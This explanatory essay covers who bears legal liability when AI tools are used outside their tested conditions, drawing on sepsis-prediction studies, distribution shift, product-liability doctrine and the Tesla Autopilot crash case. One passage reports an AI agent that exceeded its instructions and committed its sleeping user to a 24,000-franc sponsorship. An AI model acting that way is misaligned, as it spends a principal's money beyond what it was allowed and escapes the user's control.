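# Who is liable when AI systems fail outside their intended conditions

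## The parties, the intended conditions and the basic rules of liability

Liability rules for AI systems determine who pays when an AI system contributes to an injury or a loss. In the United States these rules belong mainly to tort law, the branch of private law that lets injured people claim compensation even from someone they have no contract with. Judges developed much of tort law in disputes over cars, drugs and machinery, and they now have to apply it to software. A recurring difficulty is that an AI system can perform well in the conditions its maker tested and badly in others, so liability depends heavily on who moved it outside the tested conditions.

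Suppose a hospital buys a tool that predicts sepsis, an extreme and sometimes fatal reaction to an infection. The tool analyzes electronic health records and displays a flag on the nurse's screen when a patient's risk is high. Its developer tested it on adults in general wards. The hospital is pleased with the results there and also switches it on in its children's unit. A six-year-old in the unit develops sepsis, but no flag appears. The nurse calls a doctor two hours later than she otherwise would have, and the child is left with permanent kidney damage.

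The hospital is invented, but tools of this kind are on the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared a sepsis warning system that researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed and the company Bayesian Health sells. Researchers who followed it through more than 764,000 patient visits to five American hospitals reported in 2022 that sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on its alerts (CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*). The device's entry in a public index of FDA records gives its stated use as patients aged 18 and over (Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device*), so the 2022 result is weak evidence of how well it would work for a six-year-old.

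In the invented case, the company said its software was for adults only, and the hospital used it for a child. Responsibility may have passed to the hospital at that moment, or it may have stayed with the company, which could have guessed that hospitals treat children and made the software reject any record with an age under 18. Or perhaps the two should share the loss, possibly with the nurse. The central question in this subject is which of these happens when someone crosses a stated limit, and why.

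### The parties

The company that built the tool is the developer. The hospital is the deployer, because it put the tool into use in a particular setting. The nurse is the user, because she acts on the tool's output, and the child is the victim. If none of the others is liable, the child and her family bear the loss.

One party sometimes holds more than one of the four roles. A hospital that retrains the tool on its own patients' records becomes a developer as well as a deployer. This can matter in law because the classic American rule on defective products covers only goods that reach the user "without substantial change" from the condition in which the seller sold them. OpenAI is also both developer and deployer of ChatGPT, which it builds and offers directly to the public. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* covers a lawsuit in which a Florida pastor alleges that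 the chatbot's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. He was both the user and the victim, so the dispute has two parties rather than the four in the sepsis case.

One developer may also build on another's model. After a teenager died by suicide, his mother sued Character Technologies, whose chatbot app he had used, and Google, which she argued had supplied a component part, the underlying language model. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let both claims go forward. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that such reasoning might make any company that licenses out a model strictly liable for whatever others build with it. This objection reads a lot into an early ruling. The judge was deciding only whether the complaint, taken as true, stated a claim, and the complaint alleged that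 Google had taken a substantial part in integrating the model into the app.

### Where the intended conditions are written down

The regulator's record is the most formal account of a medical device's intended conditions. The FDA authorises a device for stated "indications for use", meaning the condition, the patients and the setting. The FDA (2024) set out the indications for another sepsis tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, in its classification letter and made it a prescription device. Such records can also limit how far a clinician may rely on the output. According to the summary in Innolitics (2026), Bayesian Health's flag is not to be the sole basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis.

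The instructions for use, the manual that comes with a product, describe its intended conditions in detail. Developers of AI models often publish a model card, a short document listing the model's intended uses, test data and known weaknesses. For driving systems, the equivalent is the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to work.

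Contracts between businesses also define a system's intended conditions, sometimes with large effects on liability. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, a case about software for preventing heart disease. Because the licence left the final interpretation of scans and the diagnosis to the clinic, the court held that the developer owed no duty of care on those matters. Consumers get terms of use instead. *AI Enters the Exam Room* (Lanphear, 2026) gives the example of a health feature that invites people to upload their medical records and ask about symptoms, while its maker describes it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The developer writes these terms alone, without the regulatory review that an indication for use receives, and its own marketing can encourage uses that the terms exclude.

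None of these documents exactly describes the conditions the developer tested. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*, the study behind the Sepsis ImmunoScore, enrolled adults for whom a doctor had ordered a blood culture, at five US institutions between 2017 and 2022. It used 2,366 patients to develop the algorithm, 393 for internal validation and 698 for external validation. A hospital whose doctors order blood cultures much more freely could limit the tool to adults and still use it on patients unlike those in the study.

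The record is even thinner for general-purpose systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, define these systems by their ability to perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts, and note that companies frequently adapt them to particular domains. A developer can hardly list the intended uses of such a system, but it can permit nearly all uses and name exceptions, which leaves most actual uses neither tested nor forbidden.

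### Four ways of leaving them

The children's unit is an example of a new population. The task and the hospital are the same, but normal heart and breathing rates differ between children and adults, so patterns learned from adults may not hold for children.

Using a system for a new task can take it outside its intended conditions, even when the patients are the ones the developer had in mind. Suppose doctors on the adult ward start using the sepsis flag to judge whether antibiotics are working. According to Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, the FDA's description of this type of device excludes using the software to monitor how patients respond to treatment.

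Sometimes the setting changes gradually, without anyone deciding to use the system outside its intended conditions. The hospital replaces its laboratory equipment, doctors change how they chart, and an older population moves into the district. After three years, the adult ward's data differ from the data the developer used, which is a form of distribution shift. Liability law handles this awkwardly because there is no particular moment when someone did something clearly wrong. If anyone is at fault, it is whoever should have been checking for these changes.

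Finally, a user or deployer may breach an express limit. A doctor who treats the absence of a flag as proof that a patient has no sepsis breaches such a limit even on the ward where the developer tested the tool. The categories overlap. Children are a new population regardless of the manual's wording, but whether the hospital also breached an express limit depends on whether the manual only describes the tool as one for adults or forbids its use on anyone under 18. The hospital's lawyer would argue that the first wording describes the evidence, while the developer's lawyer would argue that it sets a limit.

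### Negligence

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to prove that each of four elements is more likely than not to be true: the defendant owed them a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused the injury, and they suffered damage.

A hospital owes its patients a duty of care. The dispute would be over whether it breached that duty, which depends on whether a reasonable hospital would have switched the tool on for children without asking the developer about them or trying it out first. The hospital is also liable for the negligence of its employees, who usually include nurses. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, so the hospital's liability for their negligence is less direct. The nurse would be judged against a competent nurse in her position, who might well be expected to notice a feverish, listless child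 whether or not a flag appears.

Until the early twentieth century, an injured consumer usually could not sue a manufacturer for negligence without having a contract with it. Courts have long since dropped that requirement, and a manufacturer's duty to the people its product may injure is now rarely in doubt. In the Character Technologies case, the judge found that a chatbot company owed a duty because it had created a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control. *Sampson* found no duty on its facts, so the duty could still be disputed for software that advises a professional. Even if the duty exists, the family must show that the developer was careless in designing the tool, testing it or describing its limits, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

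### Strict liability and the three kinds of defect

That problem of proof is one reason American courts created strict liability for products, which does not depend on carelessness. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* traces the idea to Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court, who argued in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* that manufacturers can anticipate hazards that the public cannot, and can insure against injuries as a cost of doing business. Many states adopted the rule as set out in a 1965 restatement of the law, under which a commercial seller of a defective and unreasonably dangerous product is liable even if it "exercised all possible care".

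Product liability depends mostly on whether the product was defective, and there are three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. The nearest software equivalent might be a corrupted copy installed at a single hospital. A design defect is in the plan itself and affects every copy. California courts test for it either by asking how safe an ordinary consumer would expect the product to be or by weighing the design's benefits against its risks, including whether a safer alternative was feasible and what it would have cost. In the sepsis case, the obvious alternative is an age check, which would have cost the developer very little. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or notice of a risk. If the developer knew that it had no data on children and left that out of the manual, the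 family would have a warning defect claim.

Even under strict liability, therefore, someone who alleges a bad design or a missing warning usually ends up arguing about what the developer could reasonably have done, much as in a negligence case.

Some states also include the intended use in the definition of a defect. New Jersey's statute, as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, requires the plaintiff to show that the product was not reasonably fit, suitable or safe "for its intended purpose". A developer could argue that failure on a child does not show a defect in a tool meant to watch over adults. The usual answer is that makers must also plan for foreseeable misuse.

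### Cause

Under either theory the family must prove two kinds of causation. Factual cause depends on what would have happened otherwise. In the sepsis case, the questions are whether the nurse would have called a doctor sooner without the tool and whether earlier antibiotics would have saved the child's kidneys. The answers may differ by defendant. If the nurse would have been just as late without the tool, switching it on did no harm, but a tool that worked on children might still have prevented the injury.

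Even where a defendant's conduct was a factual cause of an injury, a court may find the link too remote to count as proximate cause, often because another person made a decision in between. In New Jersey, June Rodgers sued the foundation behind a risk-scoring formula used in pretrial release decisions after her son was killed, allegedly by a man whom a state court had released a few days earlier. The trial judge held in the alternative that she had not plausibly alleged proximate cause. *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019), published by Arnold Ventures from the defendant's side, quotes his observation that the formula "merely informs a judge's decision". Developers of advisory health tools can likewise argue that their tools merely inform the decisions of nurses and doctors. The argument is weaker when the complaint is that a tool failed to raise a flag, since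 the clinician then had no warning to consider. Even so, Lanphear, who writes for defence lawyers, thinks causation may be the best defence developers of health tools have.

### Whether software is a product

Strict liability applies to products, and American courts disagree about whether software is one. Rodgers lost on this point too. In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie*, Krause (2020) wrote for a federal appeals court that the formula was not a product, because it was not distributed commercially and was neither tangible property nor anything like it. Information, guidance and recommendations, the court reasoned, are not products. The decision is not binding precedent, and Rodgers had barely contested the definition. A sepsis tool is sold commercially, but its flag looks much like a recommendation.

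The judge in the Character Technologies case treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Goldman's blog calls that distinction illusory, because one cannot discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The criticism has some force for a chatbot but less for a sepsis tool, where an age check is easy to separate from anything the tool expresses.

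Lubin (2025), in *On Software Bugs and Legal Bugs*, surveyed case law in all fifty states on whether software is a product and found it inconsistent throughout. In suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Legislators may settle the question before judges do. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software and AI as products. A New Jersey bill, introduced in October 2026 and still in committee in mid-November, would do the same for chatbots and would make providers liable even if they had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*).

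Whether a court classifies software as a product or a service matters less than the amount of litigation over it might suggest. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California case about social media addiction, the court dismissed the product liability claims because it considered platforms to be services, but the jury still found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026. A family suing over the sepsis tool would plead both product liability and negligence. If the court ruled that the tool was not a product, the family could still pursue the negligence claim, but they would have to prove that the developer was careless.

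## Why performance falls when conditions change, and who can know

Whether a developer or a hospital was careless depends largely on what it could have known beforehand. In the sepsis case, the question is who could have known how a tool built on adults' records would perform on children. Some changes in conditions don't appear in the data the software receives.

### Three kinds of shift

A predictive model estimates the chance of an outcome, y, from a set of inputs, x. For a sepsis tool, x might be a patient's temperature, heart rate and blood results, and y is whether the patient develops sepsis. P(x) is how common each combination of inputs is, P(y) is how common the outcome is, and P(y|x) is the chance of the outcome given certain inputs. Researchers classify shifts in the data by which of these three quantities changes, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (Lee,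 Frenk and colleagues, 2025) does.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. It can happen, for example, when older people move into the hospital's district. A 75-year-old with a given set of readings is as likely to have sepsis as before, but the hospital now treats more 75-year-olds, and the developer's data may have included too few of them for the tool to be accurate for that age group.

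Label shift, or prevalence shift, is a change in P(y), here the proportion of people who are ill, while ill and well people each look the same as before. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of disease prevention, where fewer people catch the infection but those who do have the usual symptoms.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x). Suppose a lender scores applicants on income, debts and repayment history, and then the main employer in their town decides to close. Next month's application forms look just like last month's, but more of the applicants will default.

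Real changes often mix these types, and the right label can depend on what the developer chose to measure. A heart rate of 110 can be normal in a six-year-old and a warning sign in an adult. If a tool built on adult data is used in a children's unit and age is one of its inputs, anyone who looks at the age column can see that the patients fall outside the developer's data. If the developer left age out, the change is concept shift, because the same readings indicate a different risk in children, and it is much harder to notice.

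### One test on two wards

Prevalence shift can change what an alarm means even when the software works exactly as before. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of ill patients, and 90% specificity, meaning it leaves 90% of well patients unflagged. A hospital uses it on 1,000 patients in a ward where 20% are ill, and on 1,000 in a ward where 2% are.

| | 20% ill | 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
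| Ill, alarm | 180 | 18 |
| Ill, no alarm | 20 | 2 |
| Well, alarm | 80 | 98 |
| Well, no alarm | 720 | 882 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 180 of 260 (69%) | 18 of 116 (16%) |

The general formula for the share of correct alarms, called the positive predictive value, is

(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

If a developer advertises a figure of 69%, that is accurate for the first ward but badly misleading for the second. The absence of an alarm is more reassuring in the second ward, where only 0.2% of unflagged patients are ill, compared with 2.7% in the first.

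The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed from one ward to the next. Studies of real tools show that they often don't.

### What outside tests have found

Most of these studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen well one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A change in prevalence alone does not affect AUROC, so a fall in AUROC points to some other difference.

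Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study at the University of Michigan, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis, or 67%.

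Part of that gap reflects differences in how Epic and the University of Michigan researchers tested the model, rather than the change of hospital. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and had dated its onset by when clinicians intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the federal government's and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but rested on a definition of little clinical use. A hospital that felt misled by Epic's figures would therefore have a complaint about what Epic told it, as well as about how the model performed in a new hospital.

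Later studies confirm the poor result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 from three studies of the same model, covering more than 920,000 patients. In one of those studies, the AUROC ranged across nine hospitals from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. Some tools keep their accuracy much better on average. Epic's index for predicting general deterioration scored 0.79 in outside tests, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own.

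Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version uses an international clinical definition of sepsis and is trained on each hospital's own records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 adult patient encounters at four American health systems. It outperformed the first version at every site, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92.

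The sites still differed, even though all four had tuned the model to their own past patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alarm threshold of 14 on a scale of 0 to 100, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Some of that difference may come from the tuning, but a hospital that copied another's threshold could easily miss far more cases than it planned to. At the 60% setting, 13% of flagged encounters in Michigan involved sepsis, compared with 20% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth, so prevalence alone would predict the reverse. MetroHealth's figure was higher because the model's specificity was 96% there and 83% in Michigan. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins outside hospital than sepsis that begins on the ward, which affects patients with more complicated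 illnesses.

A Parkinson's disease example better isolates the effect of moving to new sites. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* (Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech-screening model from a study of 1,306 people. Its AUROC was 0.889 on a random split, but 0.821 and 0.784 on two clinical datasets that its developers had kept out of training.

Performance also declines outside medicine. Lee and colleagues studied models that predict whether a school student will get the next exercise right, using an online learning platform's records from five school years between 2019 and 2024. They trained each model on one year and tested it on later ones. Every model got worse as the time between training and test data grew. The AUROC of one of the simplest, with about 2,000 adjustable parameters, fell by about 0.03, while that of a model with 12.4 million fell by about 0.17. The models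 differed in more than size. The period also includes the pandemic, so the exact rates may not apply to years without such disruption.

### Guarding against shift

The most direct safeguard is local validation, testing a tool on the deployer's own cases before relying on it. Patel and colleagues recommend it, as do Wong and colleagues, who note that health systems commonly skip it. When an outcome is rare, a deployer may have too few cases to measure performance precisely. If a children's unit has records of 20 sepsis cases and the tool catches 18 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* points out that a test on old records also cannot establish whether the necessary data will be available at the bedside in time or whether clinicians will act on the result.

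A local test also goes out of date. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes a sample document that calls for quarterly reviews, and for a new validation if prevalence shifts by more than 10% or AUROC drops below 0.72. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites an analysis which found that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had plans for surveillance after deployment.

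Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that are unlike the training data. An age check is a crude version. More elaborate methods measure how far a record lies from the training data or how uncertain the model's prediction is. These methods fail when a model is confidently wrong, and they can also flag unusual but harmless inputs.

A developer can also have the tool give no prediction when its inputs are inadequate. Epic recommends disregarding the second version's scores during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, because scores without one varied too much. At the four health systems, 10% to 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so those patients had no usable score in time. A nurse also cannot tell a low score from a missing one if the screen shows only flags.

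Drift monitoring tracks a system's data over time. The simplest kind compares recent inputs and scores with older ones. It can detect changes such as an ageing population or a new laboratory machine, but it cannot detect pure concept shift, however bad the predictions become. In pure concept shift, the input distribution P(x) stays the same. Because the model's scores depend only on x, their distribution also stays the same, as does that of any statistic calculated from the inputs and scores.

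*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) therefore limits detection without outcome data to drift that also changes the inputs. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a related result for models that rank shares. Under strict concept shift, estimates of the model's error based only on the inputs do no better than chance, however they are combined.

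Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, illustrates the point with 1.37 million loans made over 11 years. Altering the applicants' details changed the monitoring measures substantially, but altering only the loan outcomes did not change them at all. This result was almost inevitable because the measures never used the outcomes, so it confirms the reasoning but adds little to it. Monitors of this kind also raise false alarms. Solozobov describes a study of working supply-chain models in which every drift test was highly statistically significant but none of the results mattered in practice.

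Detecting concept shift reliably therefore requires outcomes, which can take a long time to arrive. Solozobov puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for payment fraud and one to three years for consumer loans. Hospitals usually learn outcomes sooner, but acting on an alert can change the outcome. If a clinician acts on a correct alert and prevents the predicted harm, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records, as Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) explain in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. In their simulations, a rise of 16 percentage points in the rate of intervention biased the measured sensitivity by about 40% and the positive predictive value by about 65%, though the model's true accuracy did not change. A hospital could avoid this distortion by withholding alerts for randomly chosen patients, but those patients would go without a warning that clinicians have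 come to rely on.

Sepsis alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues note that alerts may have led clinicians to order more antibiotics and cultures, which count towards the study's definition of sepsis. A court that compared a tool's accuracy before and after installation could therefore be misled in either direction.

### Who knows what

In the sepsis case, the facts that pointed towards the failure were in several hands.

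| Fact | Who has it | How others could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tested the tool only on adults | Developer | The hospital could read the manual or ask |
| The tool is running in a children's unit | Hospital | The developer could check patients' ages, if it has access to the records |
| The unit's sepsis rate, equipment and charting habits | Hospital | The developer would need the hospital's data |
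| The tool has missed children elsewhere | Developer, if customers reported it | Published studies or a shared registry |
| This child is feverish and listless | Nurse | The nurse would have to record it or tell someone |

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane puts most of the burden of foresight on developers because they have the time and computing resources to find out how their systems misbehave. Ordinary people tend to treat a fluent system like a person and so misjudge it. The paradox is that the parties best able to foresee harm currently have the least incentive to look for it. Rane would judge foreseeability largely by the developer's diligence, which would stop developers from benefiting by not testing.

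The argument is persuasive for consumer chatbots but less complete for software that hospitals buy. Researchers at the University of Michigan, an Epic customer, exposed the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model using the hospital's own records, but those records could not show how widely the results varied elsewhere. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) proposes a voluntary registry in which hospitals that use the same device would pool summary results and share them with the manufacturer and the FDA. For some devices, it also suggests periodically rerunning the manufacturer's original test data. These reruns would reveal a change in the software but not in a hospital's patients, so the registry is more useful for detecting distribution shift.

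The user would struggle to notice a decline in the tool's performance. When Wong and colleagues counted every score separately, only 2% to 4% of scores above the threshold came in the four hours before sepsis began. A nurse would see mostly false alarms even if the tool were working as well as it ever had, so she could learn very little about its accuracy from one more false alarm or a single missed case. But she can see the patient and may notice things that nobody has entered in the record.

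### How specific foresight has to be

Anyone who has read the validation studies can predict that a sepsis tool will perform differently at a new hospital, but nobody could have predicted that it would miss sepsis in a particular six-year-old. Whether the harm was foreseeable therefore depends on how specifically one describes it. A useful description is more specific than "the software made an error", which everyone could have foreseen, but omits details no one could have foreseen, such as the child's exact readings and the hour of the night. It might be "a tool tested only on adults missed sepsis in a child".

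American courts usually require the general kind of harm to have been foreseeable, but not the exact sequence of events. No formula settles how broadly to describe the harm, so each side argues for the description that suits it. Rane recounts the legal realists' old complaint that doctrines like this disguise a judge's moral verdict, and the freedom to choose the description gives that complaint some force. That freedom also affects the law on foreseeable misuse, where the parties argue over which uses a developer should have expected.

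Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses a proposal that courts treat classes of AI failure as foreseeable, even when nobody could foresee the specific failure. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not settle how to divide fault among several parties. The sepsis case supports the objection, because both the developer and the hospital could have foreseen that the tool might do badly on children. To divide fault between them, a court would need more specific facts, such as whether the developer disclosed that it had no data on children and whether the hospital asked.

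Even when a general type of failure is foreseeable, the particular failure is harder to predict with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, than with other AI systems. Yao retells a *New York Times* report from March 2026 about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The risk that an agent may exceed its instructions is familiar, but neither Heyneman nor the developer is likely to have foreseen that particular deal.

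Research can make a foreseeable class of failure more specific. Lawyers in several countries have filed documents citing cases that chatbots invented. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that inventions are likeliest when the legal question is unsettled and training data are sparse, and that they can follow a long run of correct text. If this is right, a lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases can also foresee when to expect it. The evidence is thin, however. It comes from a mathematical model of a single attention head, one of the many components that a language model uses to weigh earlier words, and the researchers chose the inputs. The mathematical model shows how such a failure could arise, but not how often it happens in real systems.

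What a party can foresee also changes as evidence accumulates. A hospital that installed Epic's first sepsis model in 2019 had little evidence of how well it worked beyond Epic's own figures. By Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using that version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Any of them would find it hard to persuade a court that it could not have foreseen the model's poor performance.

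## Foreseeable misuse and the duty to design against it

A developer that expects people to use its system outside the intended conditions can tell them not to or design the system to prevent it. The developer of the sepsis tool only stated that the tool was for adults, and its software accepted a six-year-old's record like any other. American courts often hold a manufacturer liable for a use it did not intend, and sometimes for one it expressly forbade. The fullest test of this rule on an AI system so far is *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash in Florida that is now before a federal appeals court.

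### Five questions about a misuse

Misuse means using a product in a way its manufacturer did not intend. The wording varies by state, but the analysis usually has five steps.

A court first asks whether the manufacturer intended the use. Manuals, regulatory records and advertisements count as evidence. A company whose videos show drivers with their hands off the wheel will struggle to argue that hands-free driving is misuse.

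If the manufacturer did not intend the use, the next issue is whether it should reasonably have expected that use. People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair maker has to allow for that. Forbidding a use does not make it unforeseeable. A prohibition in the manual can even help the injured person, because it shows the manufacturer had thought of the danger.

The court then considers whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the misuse or made it less harmful. Examples include a guard over a blade, or a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the cover.

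The next requirement is causation. The missing feature must have contributed to the injury, but it need not be the main cause.

Finally, a court may find the user's conduct so extraordinary that it treats it as a superseding cause, a later event that relieves the manufacturer of all liability. Ordinary carelessness rarely qualifies, since many safety features exist to protect careless people.

*Grieco v. Daiho Sangyo*, a Florida case, shows where a manufacturer's responsibility can end. A driver got high at a red light by inhaling a keyboard-cleaning spray and crashed into Michael Grieco's vehicle. Klingensmith (2022), writing for the appeals court, affirmed judgment for the companies that made and sold the spray. According to Kubicki Draper, a law firm on the winning side, the court held that such companies are not strictly liable when a consumer's unintended and illegal use injures someone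 else. The purpose of the use seems to matter more than its illegality, which cannot be the whole explanation because speeding is also illegal and carmakers have to plan for it. Inhaling a spray has nothing to do with cleaning a keyboard, but a driver who turns on a driving aid on the wrong kind of road is still using it to drive.

In the sepsis case, the hospital's decision was perhaps careless but hardly extraordinary, and an age check would have been an inexpensive alternative design. The family's difficulty is proving causation. An age check would have alerted the nurse that the tool was not monitoring the child, but it would not have detected the sepsis, so the family must show that she was relying on the tool. *Benavides* raises the same difficulty.

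### Two tests for a defective design

The two tests California courts use for design defects are also the main ones in other states. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way, so the test covers foreseeable misuse.

The risk-utility test compares the design with an alternative. Its best-known version is section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under section 2(b), a design is defective when a reasonable alternative could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". A simplified formula for this comparison is

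B < (P₁ − P₂) × L,

where B is the yearly cost of the alternative, including any usefulness it takes away, P₁ and P₂ are the yearly chances of an injury without and with it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an age check costs the sepsis developer $60,000 a year and prevents one injury to a child every four years, each with losses of $2 million. The benefit is 0.25 × $2 million, or $500,000 a year, so the developer should have included the check. If it prevented only one injury in 50 years, the benefit would be $40,000 and the check would not be worth its cost. Juries rarely have figures this neat, and they weigh the same factors more loosely.

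Under comment p to section 2, misuse, alteration and modification can each bear on whether the product was defective, on causation or on how to divide responsibility. A court must consider foreseeable misuse when deciding whether the manufacturer should have adopted an alternative design. But some conduct is "so unreasonable, unusual, and costly to avoid" that the manufacturer has no duty to design or warn against it. The word "costly" matters for software because blocking a use can take a few lines of code.

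States differ over which test to apply. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation*, a 2015 asbestos case, the Florida Supreme Court declined to adopt the Third Restatement's requirement of an alternative design, so a plaintiff in Florida can win on consumer expectations alone. This helps people injured by boldly advertised products. It helps the sepsis family less, because ordinary people have no particular expectations of a hospital's prediction software. California courts use the consumer-expectations test only for products that jurors can judge from everyday experience.

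### Altered machines

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastic-moulding machine came with a gate that kept the operator's hands away from the closing mould. The company that bought it wanted to mould beads onto a continuous cord, so it cut a hole in the gate. A young employee put his hand through the hole and the machine crushed it. There was evidence that the manufacturer knew about the buyer's practice. New York's highest court nevertheless ruled that a manufacturer is not liable for a later alteration that destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been".

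In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a 17-year-old grocery worker lost his hand in a meat grinder after someone removed the guard Hobart had sold with it. Under *Robinson*, he could not argue that the design was defective. The same court ruled that he could still argue that Hobart should have warned people not to use the grinder without its guard. Hobart knew that many customers removed the guards, and a warning costs much less than a machine that nobody can alter.

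A hospital that asked its engineers to disable an age check would be in the position of the employer in *Robinson*, as would someone who downloaded an AI model and retrained it to ignore its safety training. In New York, the developer would have a strong defence to a design claim in both cases, though after *Liriano* it might still have to warn. Comment p protects manufacturers less, since it treats a foreseeable alteration much like any other foreseeable misuse.

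*Robinson* does not protect a developer that never built the safeguard, because the customer has altered nothing. New York's highest court also recognised an exception in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), which involved a forklift with a removable overhead guard. A jury may find a design defective if the manufacturer deliberately built the product to work without its safety feature. In *Benavides*, nobody had altered the car, and it worked on the road in question because Tesla had designed it to work there.

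### The crash on Card Sound Road

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the evidence. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, a two-lane rural road that is mostly unlit. He had turned on Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Autopilot is a "Level 2" system on the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale, which means the driver must supervise it at all times.

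On roads like this one, the cruise control limited the car to 45 miles per hour, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took it to 62. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it as the car approached a T-junction. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither braked nor warned him. The car hit the Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla.

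In the owner's manual, Tesla restricted Autosteer to "highways and limited-access roads" and told drivers to give the road their full attention. Card Sound Road was neither, and it had cross traffic, cyclists and no central divider. Yet the car let McGee turn Autosteer on. The car could identify the class of road from its location and adjust its speed limit to match, so it had the information needed to block Autosteer there. Tesla already blocked Autosteer in other situations, such as when the driver's seatbelt was unfastened or a door was open.

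Tesla also had a record of how McGee drove. The car detected his hands by measuring force on the steering wheel, and it locked him out of Autosteer for the rest of the drive if he ignored repeated warnings. In the three months he owned the car, he had 23 of these lockouts, or about one per trip on his 100-mile commute. He usually pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued with Autopilot. The average interruption was two and a half minutes. On the day of the crash, he had already been locked out once and was one warning away from another lockout.

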